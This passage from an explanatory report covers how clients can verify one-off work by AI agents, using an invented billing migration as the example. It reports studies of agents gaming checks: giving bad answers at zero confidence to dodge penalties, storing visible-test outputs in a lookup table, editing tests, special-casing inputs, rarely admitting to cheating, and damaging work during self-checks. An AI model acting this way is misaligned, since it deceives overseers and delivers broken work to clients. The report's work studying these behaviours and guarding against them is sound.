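Xuan and colleagues then used reinforcement learning to reward agents for accurate confidence as well as correct answers. Let c be 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, and let q be the stated confidence, from 0 to 1. An obvious reward is

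reward = c − (q − c)²

One reward gives an agent one point for a correct answer and none for a wrong one, then subtracts the squared error of its stated confidence. A fully confident answer earns 1 if it is correct and −1 if it is wrong. But an agent that states a confidence of zero earns zero either way, so it can avoid any penalty by giving bad answers and admitting that they are bad. In one experiment, this reward reduced the calibration error from 0.53 to 0.09, but the share of correct answers fell from 43% to 22%.

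To prevent this, Xuan and colleagues designed a reward under which every correct answer earns at least 1 and no wrong answer earns more than 0. With this reward, the same agent answered 46% of the questions correctly with a calibration error of 0.30, and its AUROC rose from 0.60 to 0.70. On factual questions outside the training data, the calibration error fell from 0.61 to 0.19 and the AUROC rose from 0.70 to 0.76. The higher AUROC shows that training did more than lower the agent's stated confidence. It also made that confidence better at separating right answers from wrong ones. The models had only 3 to 7 billion parameters, and most of the questions had short answers.

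An answer to a factual question is right or wrong as soon as it is given, but a step in a long job may turn out to be a mistake only much later. Hathidara (2026), in *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?*, therefore trained agents to predict at every step whether they would eventually succeed. A 7-billion-parameter model attempted each household task six times in a text simulation. After each attempt, training compared the model's confidence at each step with whether that attempt had succeeded.

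Calibration error fell from 0.42 to between 0.05 and 0.12, depending on the exact reward. The agent completed 19% to 20% of its attempts, about the same as before, so this training did not clearly reduce its ability. But much of the improvement in calibration came from learning that success was rare. Failed attempts lasted longer, so only 6% of all steps belonged to successful ones, and the agent's average confidence fell from 48% to between 8% and 16%.

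Training also improved discrimination, raising AUROC over the first three steps from 0.69 to between 0.74 and 0.79. Hathidara then separated the two abilities that AUROC combines here, recognizing which tasks are hard and recognizing which of several attempts at the same task is going badly. The gain came mainly from recognizing hard tasks. In the household simulation, the agent became no better at distinguishing good attempts from bad ones. In a second text-based simulation, it became better at this early in the run, but the advantage disappeared over the full run.

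Training of this kind might help the company find out before the weekend whether its migration is too hard for the agent. There is less evidence that an agent can tell whether a particular attempt has gone wrong, which is what the company needs to know on Saturday afternoon. The training also requires many tasks with known outcomes. Neither experiment tested whether an agent trained on household simulations or factual questions would recognize a difficult database.

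### The cost of asking for more

Asking an agent about its uncertainty can also interfere with its work. Matsnev compared three sets of instructions for five models on five benchmarks. The first asked for a confidence score at each step, and the models completed 28.6% of the tasks. The second also kept earlier scores and explanations in view, and the completion rate was 27.8%. The third added an instruction to judge whether the user's request was complete, and the rate was 27.0%.

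Matsnev calls this *capability dilution* and attributes it to competition for the agent's limited reasoning. In some failed runs, the agent debated at length whether the request was clear, then gave little thought to its next action. With about 2,500 runs for each set of instructions, a difference of 1.6 points could still be due to chance. GPT-5.1 had larger drops on two benchmarks, from 32% to 19% on simulated websites and from 32% to 26% in a simulated shop, but none on household tasks. All three sets of instructions asked for confidence, so the experiment can't show how much asking for any confidence at all reduces performance.

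The extra question, which had agents rate how complete a request was, did make them better on average at noticing missing details and asking about them. Matsnev tested this by removing details from half of the requests in two benchmarks, for example by asking the agent to put a mug "somewhere". Results varied widely between models, and GPT-5.1 noticed only about a tenth of the incomplete requests in the shopping benchmark.

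This ability would help if the billing company forgot to say how to round fractions of a cent. It would help less with the forgotten discount, because a request to move all the billing data looks complete to anyone who doesn't know about the discount. The company can also reduce the risk of dilution by putting its questions to a separate agent, as Kaddour and colleagues did, so that the migration agent handles only the migration.

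### Handing doubtful cases to a person

Many organisations want to use an agent's confidence to decide which cases a person should check. *READY or Not* (Chatrath, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) describes a method, developed at the AI company Scale, for setting a rule for doing this. The organisation first decides what counts as a correct result and how often it needs one. It then runs the agent on a set of past cases and looks for the cheapest rule that meets the target, such as sending every case with a confidence below some threshold to a person. Finally, without changing the rule, it tests it on cases that it did not use to choose it.

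An invented example shows why discrimination matters here. Suppose an agent is right in 72% of cases, a person is right in 90%, and the person takes over 30% of the cases. If they choose those cases at random, the overall success rate is

0.7 × 72% + 0.3 × 90% = 77.4%

If the person takes the cases where the agent is less confident, and the agent is more likely to be wrong in those, it might be right in 80% of the cases it keeps. The overall rate is then 0.7 × 80% + 0.3 × 90%, or 83%, for the same amount of human work.

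Chatrath and colleagues tried the method on 750 audits of patient records with 16 agent systems. One question was whether a patient in intensive care had developed a kidney injury within 48 hours of a scan. GPT-5.4 was right in 72.8% of cases and Sonnet 5 in 72.5%. To qualify at a target of 76%, GPT-5.4 needed a person to review 39.2% of its cases, and Sonnet 5 needed review of 29.6%. Xue, Chatrath and Zhu add in *Introducing READY* that accuracy and the quality of this sorting were almost uncorrelated across the 16 systems (−0.12). They assumed that human reviewers would be right 90% of the time, so no rule could achieve more than 90%.

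These systems include newer models than the ones Kaddour and colleagues tested, but they are older than the best models of December 2026, such as Astra 6.2 max. Newer models may look better calibrated just because they succeed more often. If a new model solved 73% of the SWE-bench Pro tasks and still gave an average estimate of 73%, its overconfidence there would disappear even if it were no better at predicting which tasks it would fail. It could be overconfident again on a harder job. The company therefore needs to test the discrimination of the model it will use.

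READY's guarantee depends on having many comparable cases. Chatrath and colleagues assume the test cases are independent draws from the same kind of work the agent will do later. They also require the observed success rate on new cases to exceed the target by enough to support it statistically. By a standard approximation, it takes about 270 cases with an observed success rate of 80% to claim with 95% confidence that the true rate is at least 76%.

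A company with only one migration to run has no such set of cases. It can decide to go ahead only if the agent's confidence is above 85%, but it can't know how often migrations that pass this threshold succeed. It also can't use a threshold from the hospital audits, because Xue and colleagues state that a result for one workflow doesn't transfer to another.

The migration, however, contains many smaller cases. The agent could state its confidence in each customer's converted billing record, and staff could check the records with the lowest scores. They could then check a random sample of several hundred other records to estimate how often the agent's confident conversions were correct, much as READY uses held-out cases.

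A random sample of customers would support a claim about the average record, but it could easily miss the few with the forgotten discount. Sorting by the agent's confidence may not help find them, because those customers' records may look ordinary and all receive high scores.

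## Acceptance tests fixed before the work begins

The company can look for those customers without relying on the agent's confidence by checking the converted records against something the agent did not produce. If the check is thorough enough, the agent's history hardly matters, because even an unreliable worker sometimes delivers a correct result. An *acceptance test* is a check, agreed in advance, that finished work must pass before the client takes it over.

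### Checking the result instead of its producer

Some results come with a proof that anyone can check. Suppose an unknown program reports that the greatest common divisor of 84 and 36 is 12, and also supplies the numbers 1 and −2. A checker confirms that 12 divides both 84 and 36, and that 1 × 84 + (−2) × 36 = 12. Any number that divides both 84 and 36 must also divide this sum, so it can't be larger than 12. The answer is therefore right, however bad the program's record is. If the program had reported 6, no pair of whole numbers would have passed the check, because every sum of multiples of 84 and 36 is a multiple of 12.

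Alkassar, Böhme and colleagues (2013), in *A Framework for the Verification of Certifying Computations*, use the term *formal instance correctness* for a proof that one output is right for one input, which is all a one-off task needs. A checker is usually much simpler than the program whose output it checks. One algorithm they studied takes 15 pages to describe and implement, while its checker fits on one. Yet when they tried to prove this checker correct, they found that it left out a necessary condition. Designers can at least make a checker reject whatever it can't confirm. *Certificate-Carrying Transformation of Event-Driven Block Programs* (2026) describes a checker for automatically rewritten programs that does this, though it also rejects some good rewrites.

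Few deliverables come with a proof, so the client usually has to write tests from a statement of the intended result. *SWE-Skills-Bench* (Han, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gives each programming task written acceptance criteria and uses a language model to turn every criterion into tests that run the finished code. A failed test can then be traced to a particular requirement. The client also needs a test oracle, which is a way to decide which outputs are right. If no automatic oracle is good enough, a person has to judge each output, which *The Oracle Problem in Software Testing* (Barr, Harman and colleagues) describes as a bottleneck. The agent must not be able to see or change the acceptance tests, because it could then pass them without doing the work.

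### Five tests for the billing migration

Yaddow (2017) lists the usual goals of testing a data migration. They include loading all the expected data, transforming it according to the business rules and dealing correctly with invalid entries. For the billing company, these goals could lead to five tests:

| Test | What must hold | A fault it would catch |
|---|---|---|
| Record counts | Every old customer, charge and payment number appears exactly once in the new system | An import that stopped early or ran twice |
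| Field comparison | Every field matches its old value after the agreed conversions | A swapped day and month |
| Recomputed balances | Each balance equals the charges on archived invoices minus the payments on bank statements | An agreed conversion that wrongly turns refunds into charges |
| Replayed invoices | The new system reproduces the past year's invoices to the cent | A missing pricing rule |
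| Bad entries | The new system refuses 200 deliberately faulty entries, such as a payment dated 31 February | Missing checks on input |

Record counts are easy to check but can miss errors. If the import swaps two customers' payments, the number of records and the total amount stay the same. For this reason, the consultancy Data Excellence (2018) argues that samples and counts aren't enough for critical data. It describes a migration in which it compared every business field before and after, making 280 million comparisons across 90 million records. It says the usual practice is to check 5% of the data or less.

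Replaying the invoices could expose the forgotten discount because the test compares the new system with what the old one did, rather than with anyone's description of it. The old system applied the discount every month, so the replayed invoices would be too high for the customers who have it. The company has to replay every customer's invoices, not just a sample. The test would still miss a discount that first applies next spring, and it would treat any mistake in the old invoices as correct.

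All five tests check data and amounts, and none sends an invoice to a customer. If the new mail server stops accepting messages after the first 5,000, the migration will still pass every test, but most customers will receive no invoice on Monday.

The British bank TSB had a failure of this kind when it moved about 5.2 million customers to a new platform over a weekend in April 2018. The data migrated successfully, according to the Bank of England, but the platform immediately had technical failures. The Prudential Regulation Authority's *Final Notice* (2022) describes one cause. Two data centres were supposed to run side by side, and TSB had planned to test them that way, but a few weeks before the move its IT staff informally agreed to test only one. After the move, configuration errors between the two centres broke customers' sessions in the mobile app and online banking. Testing both centres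 might have revealed some of these errors, which no comparison of data could have shown.

### Four gaps between the client's wishes and the running system

*Who Verifies the Builder?* (Sion and April, 2026) divides the difference between what a client wants and what happens in use into four gaps. The billing examples here are invented.

| Gap | Lies between | Billing example | What can close it |
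|---|---|---|---|
| Requirement | What the client wants and the specification | The specification omits the discount | People who know the business |
| Conformance | The specification and the program | The program swaps the day and month | Testing against the specification |
| Evaluation | The visible tests and the specification | The program handles only the customers used in the tests | Keeping the deciding tests from the agent |
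| Model | The assumed and the real environment | The mail server has an unexpected limit | Experience in real use |

Testing against the specification can show only whether the program conforms to it, and only for the cases tested. If the specification omits the discount, a program without the discount still conforms. Replaying old invoices can reveal some of these omissions because it compares the program directly with the old system. Most new work has no old system to compare against, so the client has to find omissions by thinking about the specification and asking questions.

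To make people do this early, Sion and April propose a *Verification Contract*, which a person approves before anyone writes the program. It lists what must be demonstrated before release, much like the claims in an assurance case. For example, a billing requirement might be that each payment counts once, even if the bank sends its file twice. The contract restates this as a claim that a test could disprove, namely that loading any payment file a second time changes no balance. It also states the evidence required, perhaps the results of loading twice every file from the past year and 10,000 randomly generated ones. Finally, it records open questions, such as whether two equal payments from one customer on the same day are duplicates.

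The contract's length depends on the number of requirements, not the amount of code, so a person can still read it when an agent has written more code than anyone could review. If a test fails, the agent learns which input caused the failure and which claim the code violated, but it doesn't see the test itself, because it could then write code to fit the test.

### Whose tests find more faults

An agent that writes a program usually also writes tests for it. Sion and April compared these tests with those written by a *verifier*, a second agent that starts in a fresh context, without the first agent's reasoning. They registered their main comparisons before running the study.

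They used three small services written in Python, each with ten requirements. Sion and April wrote one for documents and payments. Models from two other companies wrote the others, for room booking and equipment loans. Together, the services contained 46 *seeded faults*, which are mistakes inserted on purpose. Each fault was one small change that the visible tests missed and a hidden set of tests caught.

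The builder, Claude Sonnet 5.5, received the specification and the visible tests, then wrote a program and its own tests. A fresh verifier running the same model wrote tests from the specification alone, then added more after seeing the code. Variants of the experiment used only one of these two steps or had GPT-5.5 do both. Every variant ran five times per service, for 15 builds in all.

| Who wrote the tests | Seeded faults detected | Wrong tests | Correct programs blocked, out of 15 |
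|---|---|---|---|
| The builder | 85.1% | 0.6% | 0 |
| Fresh verifier, specification only | 90.6% | 1.9% | 6 |
| Fresh verifier, code visible from the start | 93.7% | 1.0% | 6 |
| Fresh verifier, specification then code | 95.4% | 0.7% | 8 |
| GPT-5.5, specification then code | 85.1% | 2.3% | 0 |

The main comparison is between the builder's tests and those of the fresh verifier that used both steps. Of the 46 faults, the verifier detected 11 more often than the builder did, the builder detected one fault more often, and they tied on the other 34. If neither were better, a split of 11 to 1 or more lopsided would occur only about 0.6% of the time (p = 0.006). The verifier's advantage came from two of the services; on equipment loans, both found the same 14 of 15 faults in every run.

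The builder's tests and the fresh verifier's tests differed on faults in behavior that the builder had implemented correctly but never tested. For example, a payment request carries a label so that a repeated request doesn't charge the customer twice. The specification and the builder's program both tied this label to the user. One seeded fault tied it to the login session instead, so a customer who logged in again and retried could pay twice. In ten opportunities to catch this fault or a similar one, the builder's tests caught none and the fresh verifier's tests caught six.

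Using another provider's model didn't help. GPT-5.5 did worse than the fresh Claude verifier on 13 faults and better on none. The comparison covered only one pair of models, so GPT-5.5 may simply have been the weaker tester. Still, the result is evidence against assuming that a model from a different provider will automatically find more faults.

Starting from the specification also exposed some of its ambiguities. Sion and April had deliberately left five points open in the document service's specification. Claude verifiers that read the specification before the code asked about two of them in most runs, while the builder and the verifier that saw the code from the start never did. None of them asked whether an administrator may read every document, and the billing company would want an agent to raise that kind of question about old discounts.

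The results on release decisions are less encouraging. All 15 programs were correct, so the study can show how often the tests would have blocked good programs, but not how often they would have blocked bad ones. If any failed test blocked release, the best-performing verifier would have blocked 8 of the 15, although only 0.7% of its tests were wrong. A single wrong test can block a program, and if each of 100 tests independently has a 0.7% chance of being wrong, there is about a 50% chance that at least one is. GPT-5.5's wrong tests blocked nothing because the builder's programs passed them.

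At first the rule had blocked 14 of the 15. Sion and April's own software ran some of the verifiers' tests incorrectly, so those tests failed on every program. In one run the builder identified the problem and left its code unchanged. Sion and April conclude that whoever decides on release should see which tests the builder disputes and why, not just a verdict. They tested neither the Verification Contract nor its effect on people's decisions, and they list data migrations among the open problems.

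### How far visible tests overstate correctness

The builder in that study showed no evaluation gap, since every program that passed the visible tests also passed the hidden ones. *SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026) found large gaps on bigger programs, with older models. Its 30 tasks range from a reader for a common data format (about 1,500 lines of code) to an operating system kernel (about 110,000). The visible tests check each feature separately, and the hidden tests combine features in ways the specification already requires. The gap is the share of visible tests passed minus the share of hidden tests passed.

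Nearly all agents scored close to perfect on the visible tests. The 90th-percentile gap grew by about 27 percentage points for every tenfold increase in program size. The worst gap was 21 points on tasks under 10,000 lines and 100 points on tasks over 25,000 lines. Size is only a rough guide (R² = 0.21), because some small programs have features that interact in difficult ways.

| Program | Visible tests passed | Held-out tests passed |
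|---|---|---|
| Lookup table posing as a C compiler | 97% | 0% |
| Genuine compiler from the same run | 53% | 43% |
| SQL database with isolated features | 100% | 35% |
| Claude's C Compiler | 97.8% | 83.3% |

A compiler translates a program into instructions a machine can run. In the most extreme case, the agent ran the visible test programs through an existing compiler, stored the outputs in a 2,900-line table and looked them up. The same run had earlier produced a real compiler, but the search procedure kept the lookup table because it scored higher on the visible tests.

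Zhao and colleagues call the whole gap *reward hacking*, meaning earning a good score without achieving the goal behind it. By their own classification, though, deliberate exploits were rare. Far more often, the agent built features that worked separately but not together. In the SQL database, for example, a query that joined two tables and then grouped the results did not run. The distinction affects the remedy, though it may not matter to a client who gets a broken database. When Zhao and colleagues added combined features to the visible tests, the gap for the SQL database fell from 35 points to 9. For the C compiler it rose by 25 points, apparently because the agent couldn't satisfy all the tests at once.

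Claude Opus 4.6 built Claude's C Compiler under human supervision, and the compiler passed a well-known suite of more than 900 test programs. It lost points on the held-out tests almost entirely because it accepted faulty programs that a compiler should reject. The well-known suite contained only valid programs, so nobody had checked for this. The billing company's test with bad entries guards against the same omission.

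The company can split its own tests into visible and held-out sets. It could give the agent nine months of old invoices, which might help it discover the discount, and keep three months out of its reach until the replay. An agent that copied old amounts instead of calculating them would then fail.

### Tests that contradict the specification

A low score on held-out tests can reflect either inability or a shortcut. Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini (2025) separated the two in *ImpossibleBench* by altering tests to contradict the written specification, so that an agent could pass only by violating the specification. They instructed agents to stop and report faulty tests.

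On realistic programming tasks, GPT-5 passed 76% of the time when one test result had been altered and 54% of the time when the tests contradicted each other. On short, self-contained problems with one altered result, it passed 2.9% of the time. Some agents edited the tests despite instructions not to. Others wrote code that recognized the test input, or redefined what "equal" meant so that every comparison succeeded.

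Zhong and colleagues also measured what reduced this behaviour. On short problems with contradictory tests, stricter instructions cut GPT-5's rate from 92% to 1%. On the realistic tasks, letting GPT-5 flag a task for a person cut its rate from 54% to 9%, but the same option helped Claude Opus 4.1 much less. Making the tests read-only stopped agents from editing them but left the other shortcuts available. Hiding the tests brought the rate close to zero, but agents also solved fewer ordinary tasks because they lost useful feedback. A client can limit that loss by showing the agent some tests and hiding the ones that decide acceptance.

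These figures are out of date for the newest models. Ozer, Demir and Akbas (2026), in *Criminal Career Patterns in Artificial Intelligence*, gave 44 model versions the same 20 small tasks under three levels of pressure. Each task included one test that contradicted the specification. Agents cheated in 64% of the 2,640 attempts. Claude Opus 5.5, Sonnet 5.5, Haiku 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol never did, while Kimi K3.1 Pro did in 90% of its attempts. By the 3/n rule, a model that never cheated in its 60 attempts could still have a cheating rate of up to 5%, and possibly more, since the attempts reused the same 20 tasks.

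When Ozer and colleagues predicted each version's rate from those of the other versions in its family, their predictions were off by 23.5 percentage points on average. The billing company should therefore test the exact version it plans to use. Testing cost Ozer and colleagues only about $3 per version. The company shouldn't expect an agent that cheats to admit it. In *Pressure, Context, and Machine Self-Control* (2026), which used similar tasks, agents clearly explained the contradiction in only 72 of the 264 attempts in which they cheated.

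*Maintaining Benchmarks Against Increasingly Capable Agents* (2026) reports a similar improvement in its audit of passes on SWE-bench Pro. It found rule violations in 73% of the passing tasks it examined for Claude Fable 5 and in 11% for Fable 5.1. For OpenAI's models, the rate fell from 68% with GPT-5.6 Sol to zero with GPT-6 Astra. The audit also found newer models exploiting weaknesses that earlier ones had not reached. *CheatBench* (2026), which covers ten kinds of work including mathematical research and professional tasks, finds that cheating is still common among leading models, so an agent that no longer games programming tests may still take shortcuts in other work.

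### When nobody knows the exact right output

Even for customers whose correct invoice nobody can work out, the billing company can test for relations that any correct system must satisfy.

*Property-based testing* checks a general rule on many generated inputs. For example, the rule might be that an invoice's total equals the sum of its lines plus tax. A program can create thousands of artificial customers, including some with no charges or a refund larger than their bill, and look for any case that breaks the rule.

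*Metamorphic testing* compares two runs whose results must be related in a known way. If a customer pays $100 in one payment, the balance afterwards must be the same as if they had made two payments of $50. Entering the same payments in a different order must also give the same balance. If the balances differ, at least one is wrong, and the tester can tell this without knowing the correct balance.

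Both methods miss faults that don't break the chosen rules. An invoice without the forgotten discount still adds up, and the balance still doesn't depend on the order of payments. The company therefore also needs to know how much its tests can detect.

*Mutation analysis* measures this by using a tool to make many copies of the program, each with one small deliberate change, such as "less than" replaced by "less than or equal to", and running the tests on every copy. Suppose the tool makes 40 copies, two of which behave exactly like the original. If the tests fail on 34 of the other 38, the *mutation score* is 34/38, or 89%. The four copies that passed show where tests are missing.

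A high mutation score can still be misleading. In Sion and April's study, the builder's own tests had a median mutation score of 95.2%, but they caught only 77.1% of the seeded faults in the document service. The small mechanical changes used in mutation were easier to catch than mistakes about how two requirements interact. *OASIs*, by Jahangirova, Clark and colleagues, combines mutation analysis, which finds faults that an oracle misses, with a search for correct behaviour that the oracle rejects. A person then uses both kinds of example to improve the oracle.

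The billing company can apply the same idea to data. After a trial conversion, it could duplicate one payment, swap two customers' addresses and remove one customer's discount, then run its five tests. If all five pass despite these errors, the company knows before the weekend that it needs another test.

### Reports and slides

Much one-off work ends in a document, and no program can decide whether that document is good. *DelegateEval* (Li, Lu and colleagues, 2026) proposes a way to set acceptance criteria for such work, as part of a framework for evaluating agents that serve outside clients. Before the work starts, the client and the evaluator agree on what the agent must deliver, who will check it, what evidence they will use and how they will settle disagreements. They then divide the job into parts that can be checked separately.

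For a report on the world market for electric cars, the cut-off date, the sources to cover and the questions to answer would be fixed first. A program can check whether every price has a model and a date, whether the calculations are right and whether the tables are consistent. A qualified reviewer has to judge whether the sources support the conclusions and whether the report answers the client's questions, because working links and a long list of citations don't prove either.

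For slides, a program can check that the file opens, that the client can edit the specified objects and that the key figures are unchanged. A reviewer judges the facts, the argument and the layout. If the job includes both a report and slides, the numbers in them must match.

Some criteria, such as delivering the right version to the right person, must be met however good the rest of the work is. Someone must also judge the complete result, because a report can pass every small check and still fail to answer the question. If part of the work turns out to be impossible to assess reliably, the evaluator can find a suitable expert or leave acceptance pending, but can't lower the standard halfway through.

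*DelegateEval* is a design with no results yet. Its ten task types lack complete test materials, and nobody has measured whether reviewers who follow its criteria agree with each other or catch serious errors.

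## Review of finished work by a second agent or a person

The company's replay of last year's invoices would miss a discount that first applies next spring. A database engineer reading the old billing code might notice the discount's start date and ask what the new system will charge in April. Reviewers can find problems that nobody thought to test for, because they decide what to examine after seeing the work.

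### Adding a critic

Agents can miss mistakes even when they test their own work. *Rethinking Verification in Agent Harnesses* (Zhang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) describes a task in which an agent had to write a search pattern for dates in log lines that also contain a computer's network address. The agent tested its pattern and said it was done. A second model, the *critic*, tried a line in which the date came before the address, and the pattern missed the date. The agent corrected the pattern and passed the benchmark's test. When the agent's model ran without a critic, it made the same mistake and failed.

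Zhang and colleagues compared 17 ways of arranging checks, using seven coding models and about 30 tasks each from Terminal-Bench (work on a command line) and SWE-bench Verified. Some designs told the agent at the start to test its work, some reminded it along the way, and some made it check again or keep going when it tried to finish. In the remaining four, a critic that had taken no part in the work received the task and the agent's changes, and could run its own checks in the agent's environment. The critic was always Qwen3.7-Plus, an inexpensive model, and each agent had one chance to respond to its objections.

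| Arrangement | Terminal-Bench, gain in points | Cost | SWE-bench Verified, gain in points | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Instructions at the start | 1.2 to 3.3 | 1.03–1.08× | −1.1 to 3.9 | 0.93–0.94× |
| Reminders during the work | 3.5 to 5.4 | 0.90–1.12× | −0.3 to 3.6 | 0.85–0.89× |
| Self-check at completion | 0.7 to 6.0 | up to 1.76× | −0.5 to 6.2 | up to 1.56× |
| Separate critic | 5.9 to 9.5 | 1.13–1.25× | 3.9 to 6.6 | 1.00–1.04× |

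Without any of these additions, the agents solved 55% of the Terminal-Bench tasks and 71% of the SWE-bench tasks.

The 6.2 points in the table came from a harness that told every agent an automated check had found its work incomplete, although no check had taken place. On SWE-bench Verified this helped almost as much as the best critic, so agents can evidently find some of their own mistakes if they have to carry on. But it cost about 50% more, presumably because it also made agents revisit work that was already right, whereas a critic creates extra work only when it objects.

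The effect of the critics varied widely between models. On SWE-bench Verified, they raised Kimi-K2.7-Code's success rate by 14 to 21 points but changed GLM-5.2's by between −3 and +6 points. On Terminal-Bench, average success rose from 62.7% with one critic to 65.8% with four. A second round with a single critic raised Qwen3.7-Max's success rate from 60% to 70% but lowered Kimi's from 61% to 58%.

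### Visual work

Zhang and colleagues also set 18 tasks with visual results, such as a playable game or an adjustable 3D lamp. Raters from a company's data team compared results made with and without each kind of checking, without knowing which was which. The net preference, the share of comparisons the checked version won minus the share it lost, was −3.2 points for instructions and for reminders, +2.7 for a self-check at completion, and between +13.2 and +23.8 for the four critic designs.

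Most of the critics' advantage came from one model, Qwen3.8-Max, with net preferences of 71 to 92 points. The other six models averaged only 4 to 13 points, depending on the design. Critics that saw only the task and the changes did better than those that also saw the record of the agent's work. Requiring the critic to look at the displayed result, and not just the code, helped both kinds of critic.

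### When checking does damage

In one Terminal-Bench task, the agent had to set up a server that published web pages whenever somebody submitted new files. Qwen3.7-Max, which had instructions to test its work, deleted the file repository to prepare for another test, and this also removed the small program that published the pages. The agent rebuilt both but failed the final test. The same model passed in a run without the instructions. In another run, Kimi-K2.7-Code rechecked its server by publishing test content and left that content there, so that run failed too.

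The billing agent could make the same kind of mistake by entering a test payment in the new system and forgetting to remove it. Zhang and colleagues told their critics not to change the work under review. The company can go further by giving its reviewer a copy of the database.

### What an approval is worth

Zhang and colleagues measured how often the final work was correct, but did not report how often the critic approved flawed work. Without that rate, we can't tell how much an approval should raise our confidence in the work. A critic that catches a third of all faults will improve the average result but still let the other two thirds through. In their standard design, the harness also accepted an agent's revised work without a second review.

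In *How Much Effort Does an AI Code Reviewer Need?*, Shen, Zhang and Wang (2026) measured how often AI reviewers approve incorrect code. They took 90 patches (proposed code changes) that agents had written for Django, a framework for building websites. All 90 had passed the ordinary tests of SWE-bench Verified, but stricter tests and a later inspection showed that 55 were wrong. Claude Opus 5.5, Sonnet 5.5 and Haiku 5.5 each reviewed every patch at low, medium and high effort, and could run code. The share of wrong patches approved ranged from 45% for the best combination, Opus at high effort, to 78% for the worst, Haiku at low effort.

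*What Do Explanations and Fixes Add to LLM Code Review?* (2026) reports a very different result. A coding agent reviewing short Python programs approved none of the 157 faulty ones but rejected 26 of the 143 correct ones. In 168 runs, the agent replaced the program with its own corrected version and executed only that.

If a company believes before the review that the work has a 50% chance of being correct, approval by Opus at high effort raises that chance to about 67%. In 100 such cases, Opus would approve about 47 of the 50 correct results and 23 of the 50 flawed ones, so 47 of its 70 approvals would be right. The table gives the same calculation for the other cases.

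| Reviewer | Flawed work approved | Correct work rejected | Chance of being correct after approval | After rejection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 5.5, low effort, Django | 67% | 6% | 58% | 15% |
| Opus 5.5, high effort, Django | 45% | 6% | 67% | 9% |
| Coding agent, short programs | 0% | 18% | 97–100% | 15% |

The range in the last row allows for the agent approving up to 2.4% of faulty programs, because 157 cases are too few to rule that out.

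For the Django patches, a rejection is much stronger evidence than an approval. It is also easier to follow up, since Shen and colleagues found that the reviewer named the actual defect in most rejections of wrong patches. Asking the same reviewer again adds little. When Opus reviewed 20 of the patches a second time at high effort, it never changed its verdict.

The 45% may be too high, because the stricter tests sometimes required more than the original request did. For 32 of the 55 wrong patches, a model judged that the request might not have required the tested behavior. The sample also excluded every patch that had failed the ordinary tests, and a reviewer would probably have caught a larger share of those. This exclusion makes the sample a fair comparison for the billing company, whose reviewer would also see only work that had passed the acceptance tests. Two of the three researchers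 work for Trust My Bot, which makes a harness that relies on AI review, though the results are not good publicity for it.

The company can test its own reviewer with planted errors, just as it can test its acceptance tests. If the reviewer catches the error in each of 29 altered copies of a converted database, the company can be 95% confident that the reviewer approves fewer than 10% of errors like those. The company can also mix in correct copies to estimate how often the reviewer rejects correct work.

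### How developers oversee agents

Most organisations still rely on people for the final judgement. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) cites a study of 86 deployed systems, 74% of which depended mainly on human evaluation.

Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu interviewed 17 developers in the summer of 2025 for *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026). Sixteen used agents several times a week, and 12 worked at Microsoft, as did the researchers. The developers rarely watched an agent work. They did much of their oversight before it started, by restricting what it could do, agreeing on a plan with it and splitting the job into small pieces.

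Afterwards, the developers looked at the changed code, the test results, the agent's plan and its summary of its work. Some had the agent draw a diagram of how data moved through the program. Most never looked for the agent's reasoning. One developer read and approved every line because colleagues would make decisions that depended on knowing exactly how the code worked. Others took four kinds of shortcut, shown here with invented billing examples.

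| Shortcut | How it could fail in the migration |
|---|---|
| Judge the plan instead of the work | The plan promises to transfer every discount, but the program transfers only the documented ones |
| Treat passing tests as proof | No test covers next spring's invoices |
| Skim the code and explanations | One wrong condition is hidden among thousands of lines |
| Trust the agent on unfamiliar matters | Nobody at the company can read the old system's programming language |

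One developer released a feature written in Go, a language they had first learned within the past month. They had reviewed every line and thought it looked fine, but admitted they were "not a judge of Go". Another developer gave two agents the same prompt and felt safer when they agreed, though agents can also agree because they share a mistake.

Dhanorkar and colleagues see these shortcuts as necessary adaptations to having too much to read. Interviews can't measure how many faults the shortcuts let through. The developers also gave their agents fairly small tasks, and the same habits would probably work less well on a weekend-long migration.

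### How often people miss faults

Experiments can measure how well reviewers find faults because the researchers know where the faults are. In *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), 36 people used a coding agent to write Python functions, some of which contained a defect that the supplied tests didn't reveal. Participants could read the code, run it on their own inputs and question the agent. According to *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, they stayed confident while missing such defects because they ran generic checks that could not have exposed them.

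*(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?* (2026) gives a rough estimate of how often human reviewers miss bugs in ordinary work. Yang, He and colleagues collected 1,000 known bugs from open-source projects. Reviewers had caught half of them before the project accepted the code, and people discovered the other half later. The resulting 50% miss rate partly reflects how the researchers chose their sample. The sample also omits bugs that nobody ever found, and many of the changes date from before coding agents existed, so the rate for agents' work could be quite different.

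An AI reviewer running Claude Opus 5 found 72% of the same bugs in its five most important comments. Together, it and the human reviewers would have caught 82%. The human reviewers were better at spotting code that would be hard to maintain, and the AI reviewers were better at spotting severe bugs.

Experts with enough time can find many faults that tests miss. In *Agentic Harness for Real-World Compilers* (2026), an expert reviewed agents' repairs to LLVM, a widely used set of tools for building compilers, and judged more than 60% of the best agent's test-passing repairs invalid. Nobody checked the expert's work, so the study shows how much the tests missed but not how much the expert missed.

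*How Do AI Coding Agents Contribute to Software Development?* (2026) traced bugs to the changes that introduced them. At every stage of development, accepted changes by agents introduced bugs less often than accepted changes by people, though the difference was statistically significant at only one stage. Reviewers may have been stricter with agents or given them easier work.

### Reviewers who know less than the agent

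A reviewer can check work it couldn't have done itself, but it needs something to check the work against. In *Groundability, Not Scale Alone*, Guo, Gu and colleagues (2026) had six older or smaller models review patches by GPT-5.4. One patch was supposed to make Django reject any value other than true or false in a certain kind of search. The patch looked right and came with its own test, but it still accepted the number 1 because Python treats 1 as equal to "true".

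Omissions like this are hard to see in a patch, which shows only what the agent changed. The smallest reviewer approved all nine omissions in one set when it saw only the patch. When the reviewers also received the official test results, two of them judged all 122 patches in a later set correctly, and the smallest caught 98% of the faulty ones without rejecting any correct ones. This accuracy was partly built in, because the same tests had determined which patches counted as correct, but it still shows that a weak reviewer can use decisive evidence it is given.

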